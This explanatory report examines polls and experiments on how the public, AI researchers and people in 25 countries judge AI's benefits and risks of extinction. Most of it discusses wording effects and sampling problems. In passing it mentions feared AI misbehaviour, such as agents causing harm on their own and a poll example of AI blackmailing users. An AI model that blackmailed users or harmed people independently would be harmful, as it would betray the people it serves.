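Answers about likelihood are also not very reliable. In 2023 YouGov, an online polling company, asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. AI ranked seventh, with 44% considering it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Nuclear weapons got 70%, world war 67% and an act of God 62%, while an alien invasion came last with 25%. At least 32% of respondents must have rated both nuclear weapons and an act of God at least somewhat likely. Since humanity can die out only once, the two can't both be the probable cause, so many of these respondents can't have meant "probably" by "somewhat likely".

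The alien figure means that roughly a quarter of a sample may call even a very far-fetched route to extinction likely, so The Argument's 27% is weaker evidence of a considered belief than it looks. The two polls used different questions three years apart, so the similar figures don't mean that Americans take AI no more seriously than aliens.

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of extinction. Nuclear war again came first, with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%.

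The samples are a smaller problem than the wording. Pew, Annenberg and the AP-NORC Center (a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago) recruit their panels by random selection. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers. Many online polls instead use people who signed up to take surveys, and weight the answers so that the sample resembles the country. Some people in such panels click through without reading, which can inflate the share giving an extreme answer such as "almost certain". A margin of error of two or three points doesn't cover this or the effects of wording.

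### Before and after the September warnings

Public First began interviewing people for Politico on September 13, the day after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and days after Coxon's resignation. Readers wondered how much of the result was due to the news.

Comparing this poll with The Argument's, which was taken before the warnings, doesn't show whether worry rose or fell over the summer, because the polls offered different answers. If "likely" means the same as "almost certain" and "significant" combined, the share of worried Americans rose from 27% to 37%. If it means the same as "almost certain" alone, the share fell to 17%. The Argument's poll also covered only registered voters, while the later one covered all adults.

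A repeated question is much better evidence of change. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that in March, 55% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The figure had been 44% in April 2025 and was 53% at the end of September, so the large rise came before the warnings. However, this question could miss the kind of change the warnings would cause, because someone could read Coxon's post, become frightened about human survival and still expect AI to be useful at work.

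In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Of these, 19% chose the strongest answer and 27% the next strongest, for a total of 46%. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, the total was 43%.

Liberals have become more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% three years later. Donald Trump's enthusiasm for AI could have contributed as much to the change over that period as anything researchers said.

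YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll taken for The Economist between September 18 and 21. In it, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The title's reference to quickly rising concerns is the best evidence here that the September news had some effect, though the rise may have begun before the news.

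Most Republicans are worried about AI, though on the whole less so than Democrats. The size of the gap depends on how strong an answer is counted. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were *very* concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points. Including those who were somewhat concerned shrinks the gap to 11 points, 89% against 78%. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain.

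The public also seems to distinguish between trusting AI executives and believing that they are frightened. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in Politico's poll, about half thought that leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, and only 26% called the warnings marketing. Both answers can be reasonable, because distrusting a company is no reason to dismiss its leaders when they say its product is dangerous.

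### What people fear and what they hope for

Quinnipiac also asked in its September poll whether respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) or AI agents doing harm on their own (33%). Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and the rest had no opinion.

Most Americans said they feared AI acting on its own when asked about that fear separately, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18. Only a third chose it when they had to pick between fears, because a forced choice doesn't record the fear that comes second. UCL's question about a single top worry similarly missed researchers' concern about extinction.

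The 52% also doesn't measure how many people fear permanent harm. Respondents thinking of phone scams would have chosen misuse by people, and so would those thinking of an engineered plague, though society recovers from scams and might not recover from such a plague.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, shows how these worries can coexist. In an interview for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), he named job losses, including his own, as his top concern, and pictured self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everybody, and said that people relate to it. Theusch would answer "jobs" if a pollster asked for his greatest fear, but could well answer "yes" if asked whether AI might threaten humanity.

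Annenberg asked what effect AI would have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years, splitting the areas between its spring and summer waves. Respondents were mostly pessimistic: 69% expected harm to privacy and data security, 61% to children's safety online and 58% to jobs. Medical research was the only area where more people expected benefits than harm (57% to 16%), and Democrats and Republicans were equally hopeful about it. CBS News also found Americans optimistic about scientific advances, though pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

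Americans are more hopeful about AI in medical research than in health care. In Annenberg's survey, positive views of its use in medical research led negative ones by 41 points, but when Quinnipiac asked in March about health care, 45% expected more harm than good and 43% expected more good than harm. People may welcome a cure that AI helped to find but not want a chatbot to replace their doctor.

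People who use AI a lot are more hopeful than those who don't. In Annenberg's summer wave, 29% of heavy users expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of non-users. But in YouGov's 2023 poll on extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Early users may have read more about the subject. People can also find AI both useful and dangerous, as many of its developers do.

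Overall ratings of AI vary even more than answers about extinction. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively (The Washington Times, 2026). Of the subjects NBC asked about, only Iran was less popular. In an April Fox News poll, 43% viewed AI favourably (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In July, the polling company HarrisX found that 56% did (Barrab, 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*).

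Pew's and Annenberg's figures barely moved between March and July, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI became twice as popular in that time. The share of people who took neither side must explain part of the difference between the other polls. It was 28% in NBC's poll, 3% in Fox's and 8% in HarrisX's. People who are pushed to choose often choose "favourable", and these may be the same people who tell Pew that they are equally concerned and excited. This can't explain everything, since unfavourable views also ranged from 36% to 54%.

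The HarrisX poll is still a useful counterweight to the others. In it, 72% of voters agreed that AI could reduce the time people spend on repetitive tasks, and 71% saw the start of a new industrial revolution. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin survey from June, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked about the morality of building AI at all. Of the respondents, 49.5% disagreed that creating AI is wrong, and 35.6% thought it would be irresponsible not to create it.

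### Why so few people put AI first

In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

These figures suggest that voters who expect AI to end humanity are hardly any more likely than other voters to treat it as a priority. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without naming AI as a priority, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI. That is about one in 14 of those who expect extinction. The other 4% who named AI come from the 73% who don't call extinction likely, or about one in 18 of that group. Rounding makes these fractions imprecise. Voters who named AI may mostly have been thinking of jobs, children or electricity bills.

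Any question about top issues will produce a low number partly because of how it is framed. Still, people who expected to die because of AI would surely rank it above food prices. Like the researchers who saw a real chance of extinction without showing extreme concern, these voters may feel they can do nothing about it. As Theusch put it, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the indifference could end abruptly. He compares AI to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI matter as much to voters. If that crisis did irreversible harm, the voters' anger would come too late to prevent it.

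The poll ended in early June, before the July incidents and the September warnings, so the share naming AI may be higher now. But the much larger percentages in later polls are not evidence of an increase. After the warnings, about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but they didn't have to choose between AI and other issues, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

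### Slowing, pausing and falling behind

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly, and most of the others said the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties said it was too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans).

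Support for stopping altogether is lower and depends on the alternatives offered. Quinnipiac gave people four options in September, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. In Politico's poll two weeks earlier, 48% agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. The gap between 30% and 48% probably reflects the different options rather than a change in opinion. People who wanted AI to slow down could say so in Quinnipiac's poll, but in Politico's they had to choose between pausing and continuing, or give no opinion. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

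A "pause" can mean anything from Anthropic's six-week delay to an international ban lasting decades. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor-in-chief, makes a similar point about universal basic income. Voters say they would support it if AI caused mass unemployment, but she notes that their answer depends on whether they imagine $15,000 a year or $50,000. Voters are also more careful about specific restrictions than about AI in general. In The Argument's poll, they opposed bans on automation in most industries, with software engineering and manufacturing as the exceptions.

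Support for slower AI development is lower when poll questions mention that the United States could fall behind other countries. In a Fox News poll from before the September warnings, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In a Politico poll, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries if this made AI safer, and 37% would accept the risks to keep the lead. Fox's respondents could choose caution without acknowledging that the country might lose its lead, so the poll didn't measure how many would accept that loss. The two samples also differ, and only an experiment that varies the wording within one sample could measure how much the prospect of losing the lead affects support.

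Quinnipiac's question also mentioned a downside, and 86% still supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But the many people who think AI is moving too fast would not see a slowdown as a downside.

When asked to weigh a slowdown against competition with other countries, the public is therefore much more evenly divided than the 64% or the 86% would suggest. Politicians usually face the choice in this form, and J. D. Vance put it this way when he asked what would happen if China did not pause. However, fewer than half of Americans told AP-NORC that competing with China should be a very important goal of AI policy, so the argument may be more persuasive in Washington than elsewhere.

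Trump opposes slowing AI development, but his voters don't clearly agree with him. In Politico's poll, 44% of them wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%.

### Polls from campaign groups

Several organisations that want stricter rules for AI commission their own polls. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, paid for a survey of 2,000 adults in the weeks before its October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, the same as in Politico's poll. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. According to AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the survey took account of whether respondents passed attention checks,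 which guard against people who click without reading.

The samples in these polls are about as good as those in many media polls. A bigger concern is who chose the questions. For example, Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, asked in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and suggested making nuclear or biological weapons and blackmailing users as examples. To answer no, respondents would have to believe that nobody could use AI for anything dangerous, right after reading about ways to do it. Even so, only 63% of adults said yes, while 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

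The 63% in Demand Progress's poll matches the share in Politico's poll who saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The two figures are barely related, because a person could answer yes to Demand Progress's question while thinking only of blackmail.

None of the figures in the table of survival questions came from a campaign group. News organisations have a reason to favour frightening numbers, which attract readers, but less reason than campaign groups to want a particular policy.

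### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, says that AI was a newly prominent issue in the elections and that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills that they blamed on data centres.

AI nonetheless did not appear to settle votes outside some local contests and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. This fits the low salience of AI in The Argument's poll and AP-NORC's finding that voters saw little difference between the parties on the issue. Shortly before the election, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of people who identify with a party thought their own side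 would do better. Voters who cared a great deal about AI would often not have known which party to choose.

Trump's ratings on AI don't show that Republicans lost votes because of AI. Although 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling it before his party lost badly, people who dislike a president tend to rate him poorly on every issue.

Transformer also reported that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favour safety rules did well. This is some evidence that supporting regulation does not hurt candidates, but weaker evidence that voters wanted regulation, because a group's record in such a one-sided election depends heavily on which candidates it backed and how safe their seats were.

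Where AI did affect local races, data centres are the most likely reason. They had become prominent in major campaigns by October, and opposition to them had risen by 12 points between Annenberg's two surveys. Voters can see a data centre and may blame it for higher electricity bills. When Quinnipiac asked opponents in March to choose reasons from a list, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. A town can reverse all of these harms by closing the data centre, so a vote against one is poor evidence that the voter fears a permanent catastrophe.

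## The same questions put to experts, the public and other countries

AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability of extinction, while most pollsters asked the public how concerned they were, so the two sets of answers can't show which group is more worried. To compare two groups fairly, surveys need to ask both the same question, with the same choice of answers, at roughly the same date.

Identical wording alone does not make two surveys comparable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used the May 2023 extinction statement word for word. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. Because the surveys also differed in timing and setting, the roughly 30-point gap does not establish that education makes people less worried about extinction.

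### Pew's experts and Pew's public

For the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults from August 12 to 18, 2024, and 1,013 AI experts from August 14 to October 31, 2024. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

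McClain and colleagues counted people as experts if they had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, lived in the United States, and confirmed that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so the group includes more than people who build models. There is no reliable census of the field, so the researchers could not weight the answers to match it, and they say the results represent only the experts who replied.

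Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* breaks the answers down by subject.

| Over the next 20 years | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on the country | 56% | 17% |
| Negative effect on the country | 15% | 35% |
| Positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
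| Positive effect on schools | 61% | 24% |
| Positive effect on news | 18% | 10% |
| Positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| AI likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |

Experts were more pessimistic than the public about some effects of AI. More of them expected it to harm elections (61% against 50%) and to lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%). But fewer experts expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs (39% against 64%).

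Some of the experts' optimism may come from their own prospects, as 76% of them thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. The mix of men and women in the sample also matters a little. Among experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country, and the overall figure of 56% implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the figure would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's.

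Slightly more than half of both the public and the experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Most adults (62%) and most experts (53%) had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI well, and 59% of adults and 55% of experts felt the same about companies developing it responsibly. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 60% of experts at universities doubted that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business.

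Among both experts and the public, 55% were also very worried about biased decisions, and 70% of experts and 66% of the public were very worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Experts can evidently be optimistic and still want strict rules, so the 56% is not evidence that they oppose regulation.

### Why 42% of one public and 17% of another were hopeful

The Forecasting Research Institute asked almost the same question in the eighth wave of its expert panel, from April 20 to May 11, 2026. In that wave, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public said AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The experts' figure is within two points of Pew's, but the public's is about two and a half times Pew's figure for the public.

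There is little sign that the public changed its mind in the 20 months between the surveys. Annenberg's figure was still only 18% in the summer of 2026, though its survey asked about ten years instead of 20.

The answer options could explain more of the gap. In Pew's survey, 33% of the public expected equally positive and negative effects and 16% were unsure. If the panel's format led people like these to take a side, some would have chosen the positive one. But about half of them would have had to do so to raise the positive share from 17% to 42%, and only a third of the people who did take a side in Pew's survey were positive.

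The most likely main cause is the sample. Pew recruits at random, while the panel's "public" consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies. Weighting can't correct for how much people like answering long online questionnaires about technology. Those who like them may well use AI more, and heavy users are more hopeful about it.

Experts are more hopeful than the public in both studies, but by 39 points in one and 15.5 in the other. Quoting only the 39-point gap leaves out a much smaller estimate.

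The panel's groups also disagreed about how AI will affect people's abilities. Most experts (72.7%) thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public. On making difficult decisions, 58.3% of experts expected improvement, while the public was split between improvement (36.9%) and decline (39%). But about two thirds of both groups thought people would become worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters.

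### British researchers' and the British public's answers

The University College London team took some of its questions from British public polls, so researchers' answers can be compared with the public's. Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues report that in a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey, 57% of the British public thought the same, while 28% thought the risks were greater.

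These totals understate the disagreement because they combine people who see more benefits than risks with people who see the two as equal. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54% of researchers saw more benefits and 33% saw them as equal. Among the public, only 13% saw more benefits, according to Santa Cruz Works' *AI’s Promise and Peril*, which summarises a Nature article. The gap in the share who saw more benefits is therefore 41 points, rather than the 30 between the totals. This is close to the gap Pew found in the United States.

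Researchers and the public largely agreed about harms, and both groups chose the same top three from a list: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Society could recover from all three, so we can't infer from this agreement how much either group fears irreversible harm.

This comparison is less exact than Pew's because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered in 2024, while the public sample was British and answered a year earlier. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences on major issues between researchers in Britain and the rest. They also say their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people further from a technology are surer of its powers. This doesn't fit the public, who are further from AI than researchers but far less enchanted by it, though it may be true of investors and commentators,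 whom they did not survey.

"Don't know" answers can make groups seem to disagree when they don't. When asked about companies training models on other people's work, 47% of academic researchers and 43% of those in industry wanted explicit permission from the creator, compared with 37% of the British public. But 25% of the public had no opinion, compared with only 5% of researchers. Among people with an opinion, about half of each group wanted permission.

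In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) found a much wider gap in the other direction on a similar question. Training on copyrighted work without consent was unacceptable to 90% of their 212 public respondents and 64% of their 76 practitioners. They recruited respondents through university mailing lists, personal contacts, Reddit and a website where people trade survey answers. Both groups answered identical questions, but this does little to make the comparison reliable because nobody knows whom the respondents represent.

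### How hope and fear fit together

The panel's experts are more hopeful about AI than the public, but in the next wave they also gave higher odds of an AI-driven disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (62%, against the public's 35%). Superforecasters were the most hopeful group and also gave the highest odds of such a disaster.

Part of the explanation is that experts expect AI to have larger effects of every kind. A technology that runs more hospitals and power grids can cure more people and also cause more accidents. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered the question in both the first and eighth waves, the average expected level was 8.06 for experts, 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public. In the panel's first report, Murphy and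 colleagues found that experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%.

The two questions also concern events of very different sizes. Suppose an engineer expects AI to save 10,000 American lives a year through better medicine, but also sees a 62% chance that an AI error somewhere will kill at least 50 people by 2050. Even several such errors would kill far fewer people than AI saved. The engineer can therefore say in one survey that AI's effect will be positive and in another that a disaster is more likely than not, without contradiction.

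Pew found the public more likely than experts to expect "major harm to humans", which seems to point the other way. But Pew set no threshold, so respondents decided what counted. Someone might say yes because they expect mass unemployment, while an expert who expects one accident with 50 deaths might not count that as major harm. Pew also counted people who thought harm was likely, while the panel asked for a probability. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 62% may not call it "very likely".

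People who expect AI to go well can also fear permanent harm. Suppose the engineer sees a 95% chance that AI turns out well and a 5% chance that it causes extinction. Asked what effect AI will have, the engineer can honestly answer "positive", because that is by far the most likely outcome. But if the engineer values the good outcome at 10 and extinction at −1,000, AI's expected value is 9.5 − 50 = −40.5, which is a good reason to stop it. So a survey in which most experts expect a positive effect does not show that most of them find the risk acceptable.

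Many people see both high risks and high benefits in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a study by Bao, Calice and Brossard that grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public. The public was more likely to be sceptical (25.3% against 9.5% of scientists) or to have no clear view either way (45.9% against 28.8%). *Whose AI?*, an earlier paper by Bao, Krause and colleagues, found a similar high-risk, high-benefit group in a survey of 2,700 Americans.

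*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% felt worried about the potential risks. These add up to 147%, so at least 47% must have felt both.

People who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it but can also be more concerned about particular risks, according to GovAI's *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, which draws on a database of more than 200 studies from 2014 to 2023. Among AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe. However, worry may itself lead people to read about safety.

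### Worry in 25 countries

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) extends the centre's question about concern and excitement over AI in daily life to 25 countries, surveyed in spring 2025. A median of 34% of adults across these countries were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned, according to the centre's *Concern and excitement about AI*.

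Americans and Italians were the most worried, at 50%, followed closely by Australians, Brazilians and Greeks. South Koreans, at 16%, and Indians, at 19%, were the least worried, Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports. But few people in any country were mainly excited. The largest share was 29%, in Israel. The share was 22% in South Korea and 20% in Nigeria, according to a summary of Pew's figures on Gondola.

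**China** was not among the 25 countries, but two other surveys covered it. In a 2024 Ipsos survey summarised in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, found a similar contrast in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Only 9% of people in China thought AI would mostly cause harm in their country over the next 20 years, compared with 47% in North America.

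People in **India** are less enthusiastic about AI than their low level of concern suggests. Awareness of AI is lower there than in rich countries such as Japan, Germany, France and the United States, according to Digital Watch's *Most people more worried than excited about AI*. People who have barely heard of AI have little reason to fear it, so some of the 81% of Indians who did not call themselves mainly concerned may have had no view.

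Kenya raises the same problem, since awareness of AI is low there too. It is also among the poorest countries these comparisons usually include, but the World Bank classes it as lower-middle-income, not low-income. Pollsters know much less about how people in the poorest countries see AI, and low worry there might only mean that few people have come across it.

Polls in **Britain** have had mixed results. Researchers at King's College London surveyed more than 4,500 people and concluded that the British were watching AI "with more fear than excitement". Most respondents worried that it would destroy more jobs than it creates, according to *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026). Yet in *Large Language Models in the UK*, the median answer was 60 on a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms). The King's College survey covered jobs and unrest, while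 the other was mostly about chatbots that many respondents use.

Concern about AI has also grown in Britain since 2022/23, while perceived benefits have stayed stable, according to a survey described by ITI (2025), a professional body for translators. Benefits now outweigh concerns for three of the six uses of AI in the survey, down from five. Even for detecting cancer, one of the most popular uses, 64% worried that professionals would rely on the technology instead of their own judgment.

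### Why countries differ

Income doesn't explain Pew's results well. South Korea is more than ten times as rich per person as India, but the two were almost equally unworried. Brazil is much poorer than Italy and about as worried. Income fits better with the results of a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted around the end of 2024. It found that about three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced ones.

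Trust in government is a somewhat better explanation for the differences between countries. Digital Watch names India, Indonesia and Israel as countries where many adults trust their own government to regulate AI. India had one of the lowest levels of concern and Israel the highest level of excitement. People who expect the state to keep AI in check have less reason to fear it. But people who see little danger in AI may think it easy to regulate, so the cause could run the other way, and three countries are too few to tell.

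Another popular theory is that people welcome new technology where living standards have risen quickly within their lifetimes. It fits the optimism in China, India and South Korea, and the pessimism in Italy and Greece after years of stagnation. It doesn't fit Australia, which went almost three decades without a recession before 2020, yet about half its adults are mainly concerned about AI. The theory might still hold for very fast growth. A much better test would be to ask people whether their own lives had improved and compare the answers within each country, but none of these surveys did this.

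Translation could account for some of the differences between countries, because "concerned" may be a stronger word in one language than in another. It is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since about half of adults were mainly concerned in countries where people speak English, Italian, Portuguese and Greek, and people in China appear optimistic on two differently worded questions. Translation is harder to rule out as the cause of smaller differences, such as a five-point gap between two countries.

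Online samples are a more serious problem. Ipsos and the Melbourne team recruited respondents online, and in countries such as India and Nigeria, people who answer online surveys tend to be younger, richer and better educated than average. Pew found that worry is especially common among people who are older, have less education or use the internet less. Online surveys in poor countries therefore miss many of the people most likely to worry, and make those countries look more hopeful than they are. In Britain the bias is smaller and easier to avoid. The research organisation NatCen, for example, recruits its panel through random sampling and interviews some members by telephone.

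Online sampling can't fully explain the gap between Asia and the United States either, because Pew interviewed people in India face to face and Indians were still among the least worried. The gap is probably real but smaller than in the Ipsos and Melbourne surveys.

Reasoning from countries to individuals is also risky. Within countries, people with less internet access worry more. Yet Indians know less about AI than Americans do and, on average, worry less. The national averages therefore cannot show whether wider internet access would make Indians more or less worried.

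### What the country rankings leave out

Few multinational surveys ask about irreversible harm. Pew's question about daily life measures fear of such harm as poorly abroad as it does in the United States. A South Korean who is equally concerned and excited may think extinction more likely than a worried American does. The World Risk Poll asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people over 20 years, so someone who expected decades of benefits followed by a catastrophe would have answered "help".

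*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, comes closer. It measures perceived benefits and perceived risks separately, with four statements for each, because the same person may rate both highly. One of the risk statements is that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity, but the study combines it with statements about social, economic and political dangers into a single score. On a five-point scale, someone who gave the existential statement a 1 and the other three a 5 would average 4, the same as someone who gave all four a 4, even though only the second person agrees that AI could pose an existential threat.

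Even the answers to that one statement would need careful reading, because respondents can agree with a statement about "unchecked" risks even if they trust governments to do the checking. Ranking countries by fear of permanent harm would require a question more like AI Impacts', which asks for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The question would also have to be put to random samples that include people who are not online.

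## Experiments on question wording and persuasion

Asking people in every country for a probability of extinction would still produce unreliable numbers, though it would make their fears easier to compare. In one survey, college graduates put the chance of human extinction this century at 5% when they answered in percentages, and about 750,000 times lower when they answered in odds. Arguments and news stories about AI have changed people's answers far less than this difference in format did.

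### What random assignment adds

An ordinary poll records people's answers but can't show what caused them. In a randomised experiment, such as AI Impacts' test of different versions of its questions, researchers randomly choose which version of a question or message each person gets. The groups then differ only by chance in age, politics and everything else, including things nobody measured, so any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the version they got.

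If about half of people agree with a statement, chance alone can easily produce a difference of six percentage points between two groups of 500. With 1,200 people in each group, that falls to four points, so researchers need thousands of people to detect a modest effect.

An experiment can identify a cause even if its participants don't resemble the whole country, though the effect may be larger or smaller in other people. Random assignment can show how much the wording of a question affects the answers, but not which wording is right.

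### Five per cent, or one in 15 million

*Forecasting Existential Risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its 2022 tournament, includes two surveys whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 differed 750,000-fold. In the first, 912 college graduates, surveyed in addition to the tournament's experts and superforecasters, gave a median of 5%, or one in 20. In the follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance, and the median was one in 15 million.

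Those figures are for extinction from any cause. For extinction caused by AI, the median went from 2% to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

The surveys differed in more than format. Before answering in odds, participants saw ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They were also asked for odds in a later survey, whereas a controlled experiment would have asked a random half of one group. A better test would randomly assign people to four groups, answering in percentages or odds, with or without the examples. Still, chance or changes of opinion between the surveys could not plausibly explain a gap this large.

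Both medians are hard to believe. Taken literally, the second means that humanity is less likely to die out this century than a given baby is to become president. The first may be high because people mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, where a typical number is between 5% and 95%, while the second may be low because they associate odds with lotteries.

The ratio between the answers varied much less than the answers themselves. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds. People seem to have had a fairly steady sense of how AI compares with other threats, but almost none of how high the numbers should be.

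The size of the estimated risk matters a great deal for policy. A 2% chance of extinction means more than 160 million expected deaths, while a one-in-30-million chance means fewer than 300.

AI Impacts also collects percentages, so its typical researcher's answer of 5% could have the same weakness. Katja Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone who meant one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. She also finds it hard to believe that the many answers of 10% or 50% were all clumsy attempts at tiny numbers. The college graduates' answers weaken this argument, because half of them had also given 5% or more and the median still collapsed.

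Her other replies are stronger. She knows of no other study that has found the effect. Even if the effect is real, odds may not give more accurate answers than percentages. She would also expect people who think hard about AI risk to come across other rare events and lower their estimates, but researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers.

People who work with probabilities every day should be harder to sway, but the effect on them could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the researchers' median by a factor of only 100, it would fall from 5% to one in 2,000. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random half of its next sample the odds version of the question.

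AI Impacts has already seen a milder effect of this kind in polls of about 570 Americans, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Some people typed a probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, some moved a slider, and others pressed buttons for ranges. Those with buttons gave substantially lower answers, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer seem reasonable.

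### Testing the arguments

In the same polls, people gave a probability, read one of eleven arguments, rated it and gave a probability again. Of the about 500 people in the main round, 20% (roughly 100) raised their answer, 15% (roughly 75) lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The difference between the number who raised their answer and the number who lowered it is borderline statistically significant. The average answer rose by about 1.3 percentage points, and the overall average across the polls was 24%.

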